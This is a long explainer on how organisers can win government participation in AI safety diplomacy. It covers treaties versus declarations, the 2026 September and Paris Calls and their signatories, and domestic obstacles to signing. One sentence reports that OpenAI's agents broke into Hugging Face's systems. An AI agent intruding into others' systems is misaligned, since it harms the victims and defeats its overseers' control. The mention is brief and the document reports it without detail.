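# How to Win Country Participation in AI Safety Diplomacy When AI Developers and Safety Researchers Are Already on Board

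## What does it mean for a country to take part in AI safety diplomacy?

AI safety diplomacy is the effort to get governments to agree on how to manage the dangers of the most capable AI systems. People might use such a system to build a weapon or attack a computer network, or the system might act outside its operators' control. This diplomacy takes place at the United Nations, in smaller groups of countries, in expert meetings, and at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

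Frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the researchers who study the risks have often backed safety initiatives before governments have, so an organiser can end up with their support but no participating states. To recruit states, the organiser first needs to know what to ask of them, because taking part can mean anything from sending a civil servant to a two-day meeting to rewriting national law.

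The goals of AI safety diplomacy have been fairly stable. Before the first summit, Garfinkel and Heim collected ideas from an expert workshop in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* These included joint statements by states, commitments from AI companies, and first steps toward new international institutions that could do research, set standards, and evaluate and audit systems. The Paris Call of November 2026, which governments and companies signed together, covers independent evaluations, incident reports and mechanisms for interrupting a model, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In practice, organisers want governments to test models by common methods, tell one another when a system causes harm or nearly does, and put limits on systems too dangerous to release. Some also want a standing body to oversee this work.

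### The ladder of participation

Participation is anything a government does in an initiative, and it comes in degrees. A government can attend meetings, speak, endorse a text, contribute money, join a body, ratify a treaty and comply with it. Marenia, a hypothetical country, has ten million people, an elected parliament, an enthusiastic digital ministry and no frontier AI developer.

When Marenia receives an invitation to a summit, its digital minister can probably accept after consulting the foreign ministry. For a formal treaty conference, the delegates also need credentials, which authorise them to take part and to sign the conference's final record, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). Attending commits Marenia only to travel costs.

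Speaking takes more preparation, since the minister needs a national position and other ministries will want to see it first. A speech can also have legal effect, though it rarely does. The International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop nuclear tests in the South Pacific, as Hollis (2020) recalls in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a report for the committee of jurists that advises the Organization of American States. A Marenian minister who only means to be encouraging should avoid wording that sounds like a legal commitment.

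Endorsement is public support for a text that is not legally binding. The prime minister or the responsible minister normally decides, without a vote in parliament. Marenia is now listed as a supporter, and other governments will expect it to act accordingly. A country can also attend and speak without endorsing the text. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, gave a speech warning against regulation that could hold AI back. Sixty-one countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

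Paying involves the finance ministry, which had no reason to care before, and usually parliament too, through the budget. A one-off grant commits Marenia only to that sum. An annual contribution is harder to win, because the next government has to find the money too. If a treaty requires the payment, lawmakers may have a formal say. According to an older UK Parliament factsheet, treaties with direct financial implications need Parliament's assent because they affect revenue.

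The requirements for joining a body depend on how it was set up. If it is a network of national testing institutes, Marenia's institute might sign a memorandum of understanding, a less formal instrument that does not require ratification, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Marenia would then have to contribute staff time and shared methods, and perhaps some test results. The powers of ministries and agencies vary by country, though. Hollis reports that Mexican law lets federal entities make agreements under international law, while Colombia does not recognise its ministries' agreements as binding under international law. If the body rests on a treaty, Marenia has to ratify the treaty before it can become a member, so the steps do not always come in the same order.

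Ratification is how a state that has signed a treaty accepts its obligations. Marenia's government signs, obtains whatever approval its constitution requires (in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate), and passes any laws it will need. It then deposits a formal instrument with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in parliament is not enough without that deposit. Between signature and ratification, Marenia's only obligation is to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, as the United Nations points out, and governments use this to delay.

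The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a convention on AI, human rights and democracy that shows how long it can take to get from signing a treaty to ratifying it. The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and ratified it on 15 May 2026. In between, the European Parliament had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU was still the only one to have ratified. Under Council of Europe rules, the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's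 member states, and the EU is not a member state.

Once a treaty is in force for Marenia, international law obliges the country to comply with it in good faith, and the foreign ministry cannot do that alone. Parliament has to give a regulator the power to demand test results from companies, the finance ministry has to pay for people who can interpret them, and the courts have to uphold the regulator when a company objects. Compliance requires Marenia to change what happens to AI systems on its territory, whereas the earlier rungs mostly change what it has promised.

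### Declarations, political commitments and treaties

A declaration is usually a statement of principles. The Department of Justice Canada describes it as generally non-binding, with political or moral force. A political commitment contains a promise about future conduct that is not legally binding. According to Hollis, participants who state their positions, or even a shared view, have not made an agreement until they make such a promise. A treaty is a written agreement that is governed by international law and legally binding on its parties.

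On incident reporting, a declaration might include the sentence "Serious AI incidents concern all countries." A political commitment might read "Participants intend to inform one another of serious incidents." A treaty might read "Each party shall inform the others within three days," followed by clauses on ratification and entry into force. Summit texts titled "declaration" often mix principles with political commitments, so a government's lawyers will read them line by line.

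A document's title does little to settle whether it is legally binding. The United Nations gives the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between Britain and China, as an example of a declaration that is a treaty, and the 1992 Rio Declaration as one meant only to declare aspirations. British officials avoid the word "agreement" for non-binding texts and prefer "memorandum of understanding", but according to a Council of Europe guide to terminology, some other states use that title for binding ones. Lawyers therefore look at the wording of the text, where "shall" and "parties" suggest that it is binding, and "should" and "participants" suggest that it is not. Even this is only evidence. Hollis found that some governments go by what the drafters intended and others by how the text reads, so two countries can sign the same document and disagree about whether it is law. He recommends stating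 the document's legal status in the text. For an organiser facing a nervous foreign ministry, a sentence in the text stating that it creates no legal rights or obligations is worth more than a verbal assurance that "it's only a declaration".

Non-binding texts can still have consequences. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, is now working on the subject. In June, the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). It defines such a text as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee included "as such" because the text might matter legally in some other way, for instance as a guide to what an existing treaty means. Governments may also copy its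 wording into a later treaty or a national statute. A cautious ministry therefore has some reason to hesitate over a non-binding declaration, even though this slows its decision.

Under the United Nations' *Full Powers Guidelines* (2010), only a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can sign a treaty by virtue of office. Anyone else needs "full powers", a document from one of those three that names the signer and the treaty. Marenia's digital minister, its ambassador and the director of its AI institute would all need one. The powers belong to the named person, not the post, so the United Nations suggests naming two people in case one cannot come. Countries also have their own rules. In Britain, the foreign secretary is responsible for concluding treaties even when another department leads the negotiation, according to the government's page *UK Treaties*. A treaty that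 requires ratification still needs it after a prime minister has signed.

Non-binding texts have no such common rule. Fife reports that many states lack internal regulations on which of their ministries, agencies or cities may enter into these agreements, and that some of these bodies have done so without authorisation. An official's signature may therefore mean that the government has agreed to the text, or only that one department supports it. A head of government's signature adds no legal force, but it makes the text much harder for the rest of the government to disown.

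### What governments, developers and researchers can each supply

Governments can use the law to require a test, fine companies that skip it, and protect employees who report the omission. Frontier developers provide access to their models, including unreleased versions and records of how those versions behaved. Researchers provide evidence on whether a danger is real and whether a given test would detect it.

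Countries, AI developers and safety researchers depend on one another. Without access to developers' systems, regulators write rules for technology they cannot examine, and researchers have to study it from outside. The Paris Call's signatories accept that neither states nor companies can manage the risks alone, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) want the leading AI companies in the core group of future summits because of their role in building the technology, or as observers if only countries can be members.

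Diplomats sort meetings by who is in the room. Track 1 is talks between officials. Track 2 is talks between outsiders only, such as academics, former officials and civil society leaders, who can explore what their governments are unable or unwilling to discuss in public. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes recurring Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts, with Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution among the organisers, where participants worked through sensitive scenarios in simulations. In Track 1.5, officials join the outsiders in a private capacity, so they can try out an idea without committing a ministry to it. An organiser who has the experts but no states is running a Track 2 process, whatever the invitation calls it. (Velasco and colleagues use "Track 1" and "Track 2" in an unrelated sense,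 for two parts of a summit's programme.)

An agreement's breadth is how many countries join it, and its depth is how much it makes them change what they do. The Paris declaration of 2025 had breadth, with 61 signatories and no legal obligations. The Council of Europe convention goes deeper, and 21 months after the first signatures it had a third as many signatories and a single ratification. The two texts also differ in subject, so the comparison proves little, but most governments do look harder at a text that would require them to change. Treaty lawyers can get some of both breadth and depth by pairing a general treaty that many countries can accept with an optional protocol that adds stricter duties for those willing to take them on.

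### Why companies and experts cannot stand in for states

Voluntary promises don't cover companies that refuse to make them, and they do little to keep the others on track. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. ITU reports that a civil society group graded them after the deadline and judged that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Another group might have graded them more leniently, but the companies that fell short had broken no law, and nobody could compel them to finish.

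AI safety diplomacy needs governments even when companies are willing to take part. Garfinkel and Heim note that commercial incentives and legal limits on coordination between companies keep AI labs from making some shared commitments unless the public or a government pushes them. A state can change the terms for every company selling models in its market at once by making a test a condition of sale. The Council of Europe convention also works through states. It obliges each party to address risks from private companies, and the resulting law applies to those companies whether or not they consent. The Dutch Treaty Database records the EU's declaration on how it will apply this duty.

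A developer may train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it in many others. If something goes wrong, investigators need the power to demand records in each country and permission to share confidential findings with one another, which only the governments concerned can grant. Marenia's regulator can reach a foreign company through its Marenian customers, but it cannot send inspectors to the company's headquarters unless the country where it is based agrees.

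An oversight body has the same limits. Companies and charities can set one up by contract under some country's law, and it may do good work. But its inspectors would have only the access its members chose to give, and a member could leave as soon as the inspectors found a problem. To examine a developer that objects, the body needs powers under national law, and it needs a treaty if those powers are to apply in several countries. Companies cannot get around this by calling their pact an international agreement. The International Law Commission's drafters deliberately excluded private entities even from their text on non-binding international agreements.

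## How many countries have joined the companies and researchers so far?

Leaders or ministers from 21 countries endorsed at least one of two declarations on frontier AI in autumn 2026, according to lists governments published at the time. The United Nations has 193 members.

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (the September Call) on 21 September, and 20 countries signed it. France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Ten companies signed the Paris Call, but only six countries certainly did. (It is a separate text from the Paris Call of 2018, which was about cyberspace.)

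### The September Call

The September Call began with warnings from inside the AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance of that above 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A week later Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a news agency that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with his counterparts abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

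Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre said that they were responding to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call came 13 days after Coxon's warning, with two lead states and 18 other countries behind it. A prime minister's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but the dates are consistent with it. An organiser who already has the experts' support can take some encouragement from that timing.

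The signatories made three demands, which appear in full in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
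3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. But the Call does not set up an agency, specify thresholds or start a testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later, so signing required little of them.

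Twenty countries and the European Commission have signed, according to the list on the Finnish president's page. The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and it includes Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the Commission. The Straits Times also counted 20 countries and the Commission. Reports of 22 signatories, such as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, count people. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission on a Dutch government copy the next day. Another country may have joined overnight, but Stanciuc more likely counted Finland twice, since the list has 21 names besides von der Leyen's.

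France did not sign at launch. The Finnish page lists no French name, and a day later Stanciuc listed France among the absentees, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The confusion is understandable, because President Emmanuel Macron has since argued for an international AI organisation at a meeting with Pope Leo XIV, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. The Call remains open to other leaders, so the total may have grown.

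Eleven of the 20 countries are European. The others include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and three Middle Eastern states, but none are from Latin America. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, and the rest through a head of state or government. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call on the day it came out and repeated its proposal for an institution.

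### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later Macron brought about 50 people together, many of them by video. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) reports the French presidency's list of participants, which included the leaders of eight other countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD also took part. The company executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The list had no EU official, although the EU makes many of the rules that its members apply to technology companies.

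The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Policy makers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control over the models and their misuse, for example in cyberattacks or to make chemical and biological weapons. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and build a public repository for them. They also promise to share information and develop early warning systems.

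Developers themselves commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Their commitment on outside testing is weaker, since they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could argue that it doesn't need to change anything.

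Policy makers alone make only one firm promise, to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. They "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, but do not commit to passing any. All signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires nothing in countries without such standards. Researchers share in the joint promises on evaluation and information and have no separate duties. The most specific promises therefore come from the companies, which is odd for a document that heads of government signed.

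### Which governments signed in Paris?

The latest official list, the Dutch government's of 10 November, has nine countries and nine companies, but the official lists differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations on 9 November, with a note that the list was still being updated. The French presidency named the same six countries, dpa-AFX reported. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and leaves out one company, the Tokyo-based developer Sakana AI.

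The Dutch list is more recent but wrong about Japan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi attended the meeting online, but her government then declined to join the text, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that Japan was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage.

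That casts doubt on the other two additions. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so the Dutch government may have copied a list of participants. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham joined the call and thanked Macron, but it does not mention a signature, which governments rarely leave out. The Dutch list is the only source for Sierra Leone's signature. The most defensible count is six countries that signed, two unconfirmed (Britain and Sierra Leone), and one participant that declined (Japan).

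The wording also varies, as the French and Dutch copies name verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. Canada seems to have posted its version shortly before the French presidency did, so it may have worked from an earlier draft. The difference matters to a foreign ministry lawyer because verification implies that somebody will check. An organiser can easily avoid this confusion by having one office keep the final text and the list of signatories, and by adding a government's name only after that government has confirmed in writing.

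| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Signed only the September Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates (and the European Commission) |
| Signed only the Paris Call | France |
| Unconfirmed for the Paris Call, absent from the September Call | Britain, Sierra Leone |
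| Signed neither (selected) | China, India, Japan, United States |

*The September Call's signatories are as of its launch on 21 September, and the Paris Call's as of 10 November 2026.*

Of the countries confirmed to have signed in Paris, only France, the host, had not already signed in September. The other confirmed additions from the Paris Call were companies and research groups.

### Why did fewer countries sign in Paris?

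In September, leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing and on UN members to look into a new institution, but no company signed. In Paris, companies signed alongside governments, and the text replaced the demands with promises and softened the wording on testing. It also dropped the proposal for an institution. The Paris signatories only mention "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents, and they cite the September Call as groundwork.

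The attendance list suggests that the drop from 20 signatory countries in September to six in Paris mostly reflects who attended, rather than objections to the text. None of the 15 countries that signed only in September had a leader at the Paris meeting, and all five September signatories that attended signed again. The French presidency published only who came, so it is unclear whether those 15 governments declined an invitation or never received one. They could also have signed afterwards, but the lists end a day after the meeting, and few foreign ministries approve a text that quickly.

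Short notice probably played a part. Kihara said France told Japan about the Monday meeting only in the second half of the previous week, according to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026). Officials in Tokyo therefore had a few days, including a weekend, to advise a prime minister on a text with legal and commercial implications. The September organisers also had little time. Støre was talking to other leaders at least five days before the launch, and a Canadian minister had convened like-minded colleagues on 18 September, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). But the General Assembly was bringing leaders and their advisers to one city anyway, and the one-page text required little of its signatories.

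Japan and Britain are more instructive, because both were at the meeting and neither had signed in September. Takaichi told the meeting that Japan shared the goal of safe frontier AI but that there were various ways to supervise it. She promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started in 2023 as chair of the G7 group of large democracies, and said Japan would hold an AI summit soon. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact's proposed guardrails include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, much like the Paris Call's.

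So neither government publicly objected to the aim, and each had its own process to promote. A government that doesn't sign may still work on AI safety with those that do. In October, for example, Britain renewed an AI security partnership with Canada, which signed both texts. The partnership covers common standards, information-sharing and coordinated evaluations.

Two other explanations have less evidence. Some governments may have a reasonable objection to signing beside companies they are supposed to regulate, but neither Tokyo nor London gave this as a reason. EU members may have held back because no EU official took part, but Finland and the Netherlands, which are also EU members, signed.

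Leaving out the UN institution also did not win over the large countries that had stayed away. If the institution had kept Japan away in September, Japan should have found the Paris text easier to accept, but it still declined. The United States sent Bessent to the meeting but did not sign, which fits President Donald Trump's stated opposition to AI safety measures, as described in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

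### Are the developers really on board?

Some AI developers are on board. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. According to CNA, the evaluators would have access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether a company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had posted his agreement with Amodei.

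Other company proposals followed within days. The Straits Times lists a draft code of conduct from Microsoft on 14 September, an independent-evaluation partnership between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, and safety proposals from OpenAI on the same day as the September Call. Governments drafting a text that month therefore had plenty of industry language to use. The demand for evaluators with "sufficient access" is close to what Amodei had suggested.

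Canada's version of the Paris list names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers by any definition, but Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs is known for image models, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models built by others. These three companies' signatures are worth having, especially Hugging Face's, since OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. But they are less useful to a government that wants to know whether the builders of the most capable systems will submit to testing.

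Google and Meta did not sign, as both BetaKit and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) point out. xAI is on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list, although Musk had backed Amodei's essay two months earlier. No Chinese developer is on either list. The lists don't show whether a missing company refused, needed more time for its lawyers or was never asked. Google DeepMind, at least, is talking to governments. Burnham spoke to its chair, Demis Hassabis, around the time he called for the Manchester Compact.

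An organiser who tells a foreign ministry that "the industry supports this" should therefore be ready to name the companies. Marenia's digital minister may well ask first about Google and Meta, because half the country uses their products every day. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic is an asset, but it can also lead a cautious minister to ask whether two companies are writing rules that suit them.

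The researchers are not unanimous either. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero signed in Paris, along with SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri. But CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc, who notes that the companies promised shutdown switches and outside testing without agreeing on shared limits to risk. The criticism fits the text, which sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, no deadline and no penalty. Libnanews likewise found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. But governments that want common limits first need common ways to measure risk, which the signatories did promise to develop.

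Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September Call, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. Prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour, he argued, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right that this would be quicker, at least where prosecutors can reach the company, but it would do little for Kenya or Moldova, which signed the September Call and have no frontier developer to prosecute.

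## Why is a government harder to recruit than a company or a scientist?

A scientist can decide on her own to support an AI safety text. She reads it and, if she agrees, signs it, perhaps after checking that her university doesn't mind her using its name. If she changes her mind next year, she can withdraw without anyone else having to do anything.

Recruiting a company involves more people than recruiting a scientist, but the chief executive can usually make the final decision. The policy staff bring the text to the chief executive, the lawyers look for promises that a customer or regulator could later use against the company, and the engineers work out whether they can keep those promises. Anthropic's chief executive made such a decision on outside evaluators in September.

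A company may also gain from signing. It can improve its reputation with customers, staff and regulators, and common rules would make its work more predictable. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that don't know which of the many AI principles, frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledged the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, according to A Haber. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they also want clearer rules on liability, partly to give companies legal certainty. Google and Meta still did not sign, but a company that wants to sign can do so within days.

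Now suppose the government of Marenia receives the same text. It first has to decide which ministry is responsible. The digital ministry wants the role, but the text also covers weapons, cyberattacks and liability, so the defence, interior and justice ministries each have a claim. Until one ministry takes the lead, nobody is responsible for answering the invitation.

The lead ministry then needs clearance from the others. The economy ministry worries about how the text will look to a foreign company it hopes will build a data centre. The interior ministry wants an exemption for police systems. The finance ministry asks who will pay. Once the ministries agree, the foreign ministry's lawyers review the wording, and its diplomats ask Marenia's allies what they plan to do. If the text requires money, a new law or ratification, parliament has to approve it too. Nearly everyone involved can delay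 the text, and few will get credit if it succeeds.

Clearance also tends to make texts weaker. *Living with the incoherent*, a study of European environmental policy, describes a practice in many administrations called "negative coordination", in which officials consult one another mainly to avoid conflict. They rarely work on a joint solution, because that takes a lot of time and resources. The study's case is German environmental law, but an official in any field can avoid a conflict by crossing out the sentence that affects her own ministry. After five ministries have done this, the text may no longer contain the part the experts cared about.

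A head of government can shorten this process, as the leaders behind the September Call did, especially when the text is one page long and not binding. Otherwise, a digital minister who says yes to an organiser has usually agreed only to start the process.

### A deal has to win at home as well as abroad

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a national leader negotiates with foreign governments and, at the same time, with party colleagues, members of parliament, ministries and interest groups at home. The leader may lose her job over a concession that pleases foreign governments. Robert Strauss, who led American trade negotiations in the late 1970s, said that he spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with other countries.

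Putnam's central idea is the win-set, the range of deals that would win enough support at home in a yes-or-no choice. Governments can agree only on a deal that falls inside all their win-sets. A parliament or cabinet can't amend the text without reopening the talks with everyone else. Ratification, in Putnam's broad sense, doesn't require a formal vote, and a ministry or trade union can defeat a deal by refusing to help carry it out.

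A cabinet can therefore be unable to accept a text that experts find obvious. For example, safety researchers might draft three rules that they consider a bare minimum: independent experts test every frontier model before release, governments report serious incidents within three days, and member countries share the cost of a small office to collect the results. Nobody in Marenia's cabinet disputes the science, and the cabinet would accept the testing. But it would accept the reporting rule only with an exemption for the police, and the office only if somebody else paid for it. The talks fail because the other governments insist that every country report without exemptions and pay its share.

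The two sides also disagree about what happens if there is no deal. Putnam argues that the less a group would lose without an agreement, the fewer agreements it will accept. A researcher who expects a catastrophe compares the proposed deal with that catastrophe, while Marenia's finance minister compares it with next year's budget, which looks better without the deal. A serious accident could change that in every ministry at once. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the think tank Chatham House, which argues that governments won't coordinate seriously until an AI crisis has hit several countries, and that even then they will need existing institutions to build on. That may be too pessimistic, and an organiser can hardly base a plan on a crisis.

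Putnam expects more general support for international agreements in small, open economies than in self-sufficient countries such as the United States. The September Call fits this fairly well, since Estonia, Iceland, Latvia and Singapore signed and the United States did not. But most of the world's small countries didn't sign either.

His main example is the 1978 Bonn summit of seven large economies. The American government, the OECD and many private economists wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the West recover from the oil shock. The Germans and Japanese objected that careful economic managers shouldn't have to rescue spendthrifts, and complained about America's appetite for imported oil. At the summit, Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to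 free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of these promises.

Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Officials in the German chancellor's office favoured a stimulus but couldn't overcome the finance ministry and the central bank. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately agreed with them and "let himself be pushed". In Japan, the trade ministry used American pressure against the finance ministry. American negotiators invited other countries to press Washington harder on oil. Putnam concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without the summit, but his account suggests that an organiser can ask which ministry in Marenia already wants what the organiser is proposing, and what request from abroad would help that ministry win the argument.

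A divided government can be easier to recruit than a united one. In an example adapted from Putnam, 45 of the 100 members of Marenia's parliament would accept only text A, 45 would accept only text B, and 10 would accept either. Each text would beat no text by 55 votes to 45, so Marenia's negotiator could accept whichever one her partners prefer. If 90 members would accept only A, she would have to insist on A.

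Putnam argues that publicity often shrinks the win-set by bringing in groups that have little to lose if the talks fail. President Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it. A public campaign in Marenia might win over voters, or it might alert a business lobby that hadn't noticed the text.

Leaders can also make a text easier to accept at home by presenting it as part of something popular. After the Paris meeting in November, the British government linked cooperation on AI's risks to the technology's potential for treating cancer and dementia, according to Libnanews. British voters are likely to care more about these treatments than about evaluation standards.

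### Precedent, allies, staff and elections

Governments worry about precedent. If Marenia accepts a sentence allowing foreign experts to inspect an AI company on its territory, another country may quote it in talks on chemical plants or banks. The researcher who drafted the sentence was thinking only about AI, but the foreign ministry has to consider every later negotiation. Stating that the text applies only to frontier AI models would help, though other countries could still quote it.

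Allies and rivals also judge where a country stands by what it signs. China and India signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, while Britain and the United States did not, according to Aktuálně.cz. Germany, France and the Czech Republic signed despite the American refusal, though a government that depends on American protection might have hesitated to join China in signing a text that Washington had refused. Marenia's diplomats will want to see the list of signatories, perhaps before they read the text.

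Many governments have few people who can judge a technical proposal. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Four in five of the bodies responsible for those rules had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. An agency's mandate is only indirect evidence of its staff's expertise, but an agency set up to supervise telephone companies probably has few experts on loss of control.

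The shortage is worse in poorer countries. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises a February meeting on AI governance at which participants said that Pacific island nations were still working on basic infrastructure and that many countries in the region lacked data protection frameworks. An official who can't tell whether a text is sensible has little reason to recommend it, since no one will blame her for asking for more time.

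Political change can also undo a government's work on AI. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which gave duties to federal agencies, within days of taking office in January 2025. Faveri and colleagues recount how an AI bill died in Canada when Parliament ended its session. An organiser can spend two years persuading a minister and then have to start again with her successor. Other countries will offer less in return if they fear that a government will choose to break its promise or be unable to get it approved at home. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection.

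In theory, turnover can also make governments more willing to sign. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to spend when in office themselves. In the model, a treaty binds their successors, so more countries sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The effect is strongest when little of the benefit crosses borders, so it is less relevant to AI safety, where much of the benefit does. But a Marenian government that expects to lose the next election might still want a treaty that binds its successor.

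### Why a country may stay out of a deal it likes

Even if every ministry in Marenia supports a text, the country may decide not to join, because safer AI systems would protect Marenians whether or not Marenia helped pay for them. Economists call this free-riding.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that agreements no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share a problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simpler version of the argument that uses only arithmetic.

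Suppose 20 identical states can each contribute to AI safety, for instance by testing models and making companies act on the results. Each state's contribution is worth 1 to every state, including itself, and costs the contributing state 4.5, so a state that contributes alone loses 3.5. States that join an agreement decide together whether to contribute, while the others decide separately and never contribute. If *k* states contribute, each of them gets *k* − 4.5 and every other state gets *k*.

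| States contributing | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 62 |
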